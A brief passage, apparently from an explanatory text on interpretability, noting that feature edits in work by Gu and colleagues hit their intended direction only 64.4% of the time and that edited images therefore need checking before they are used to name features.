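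The interventions are imprecise. When Gu and colleagues monitored the features they were trying to change, single patch features moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. An edited picture may therefore show a side effect of the change or an error by the second network, so a researcher should confirm that the feature moved as intended before using the picture to name the feature.
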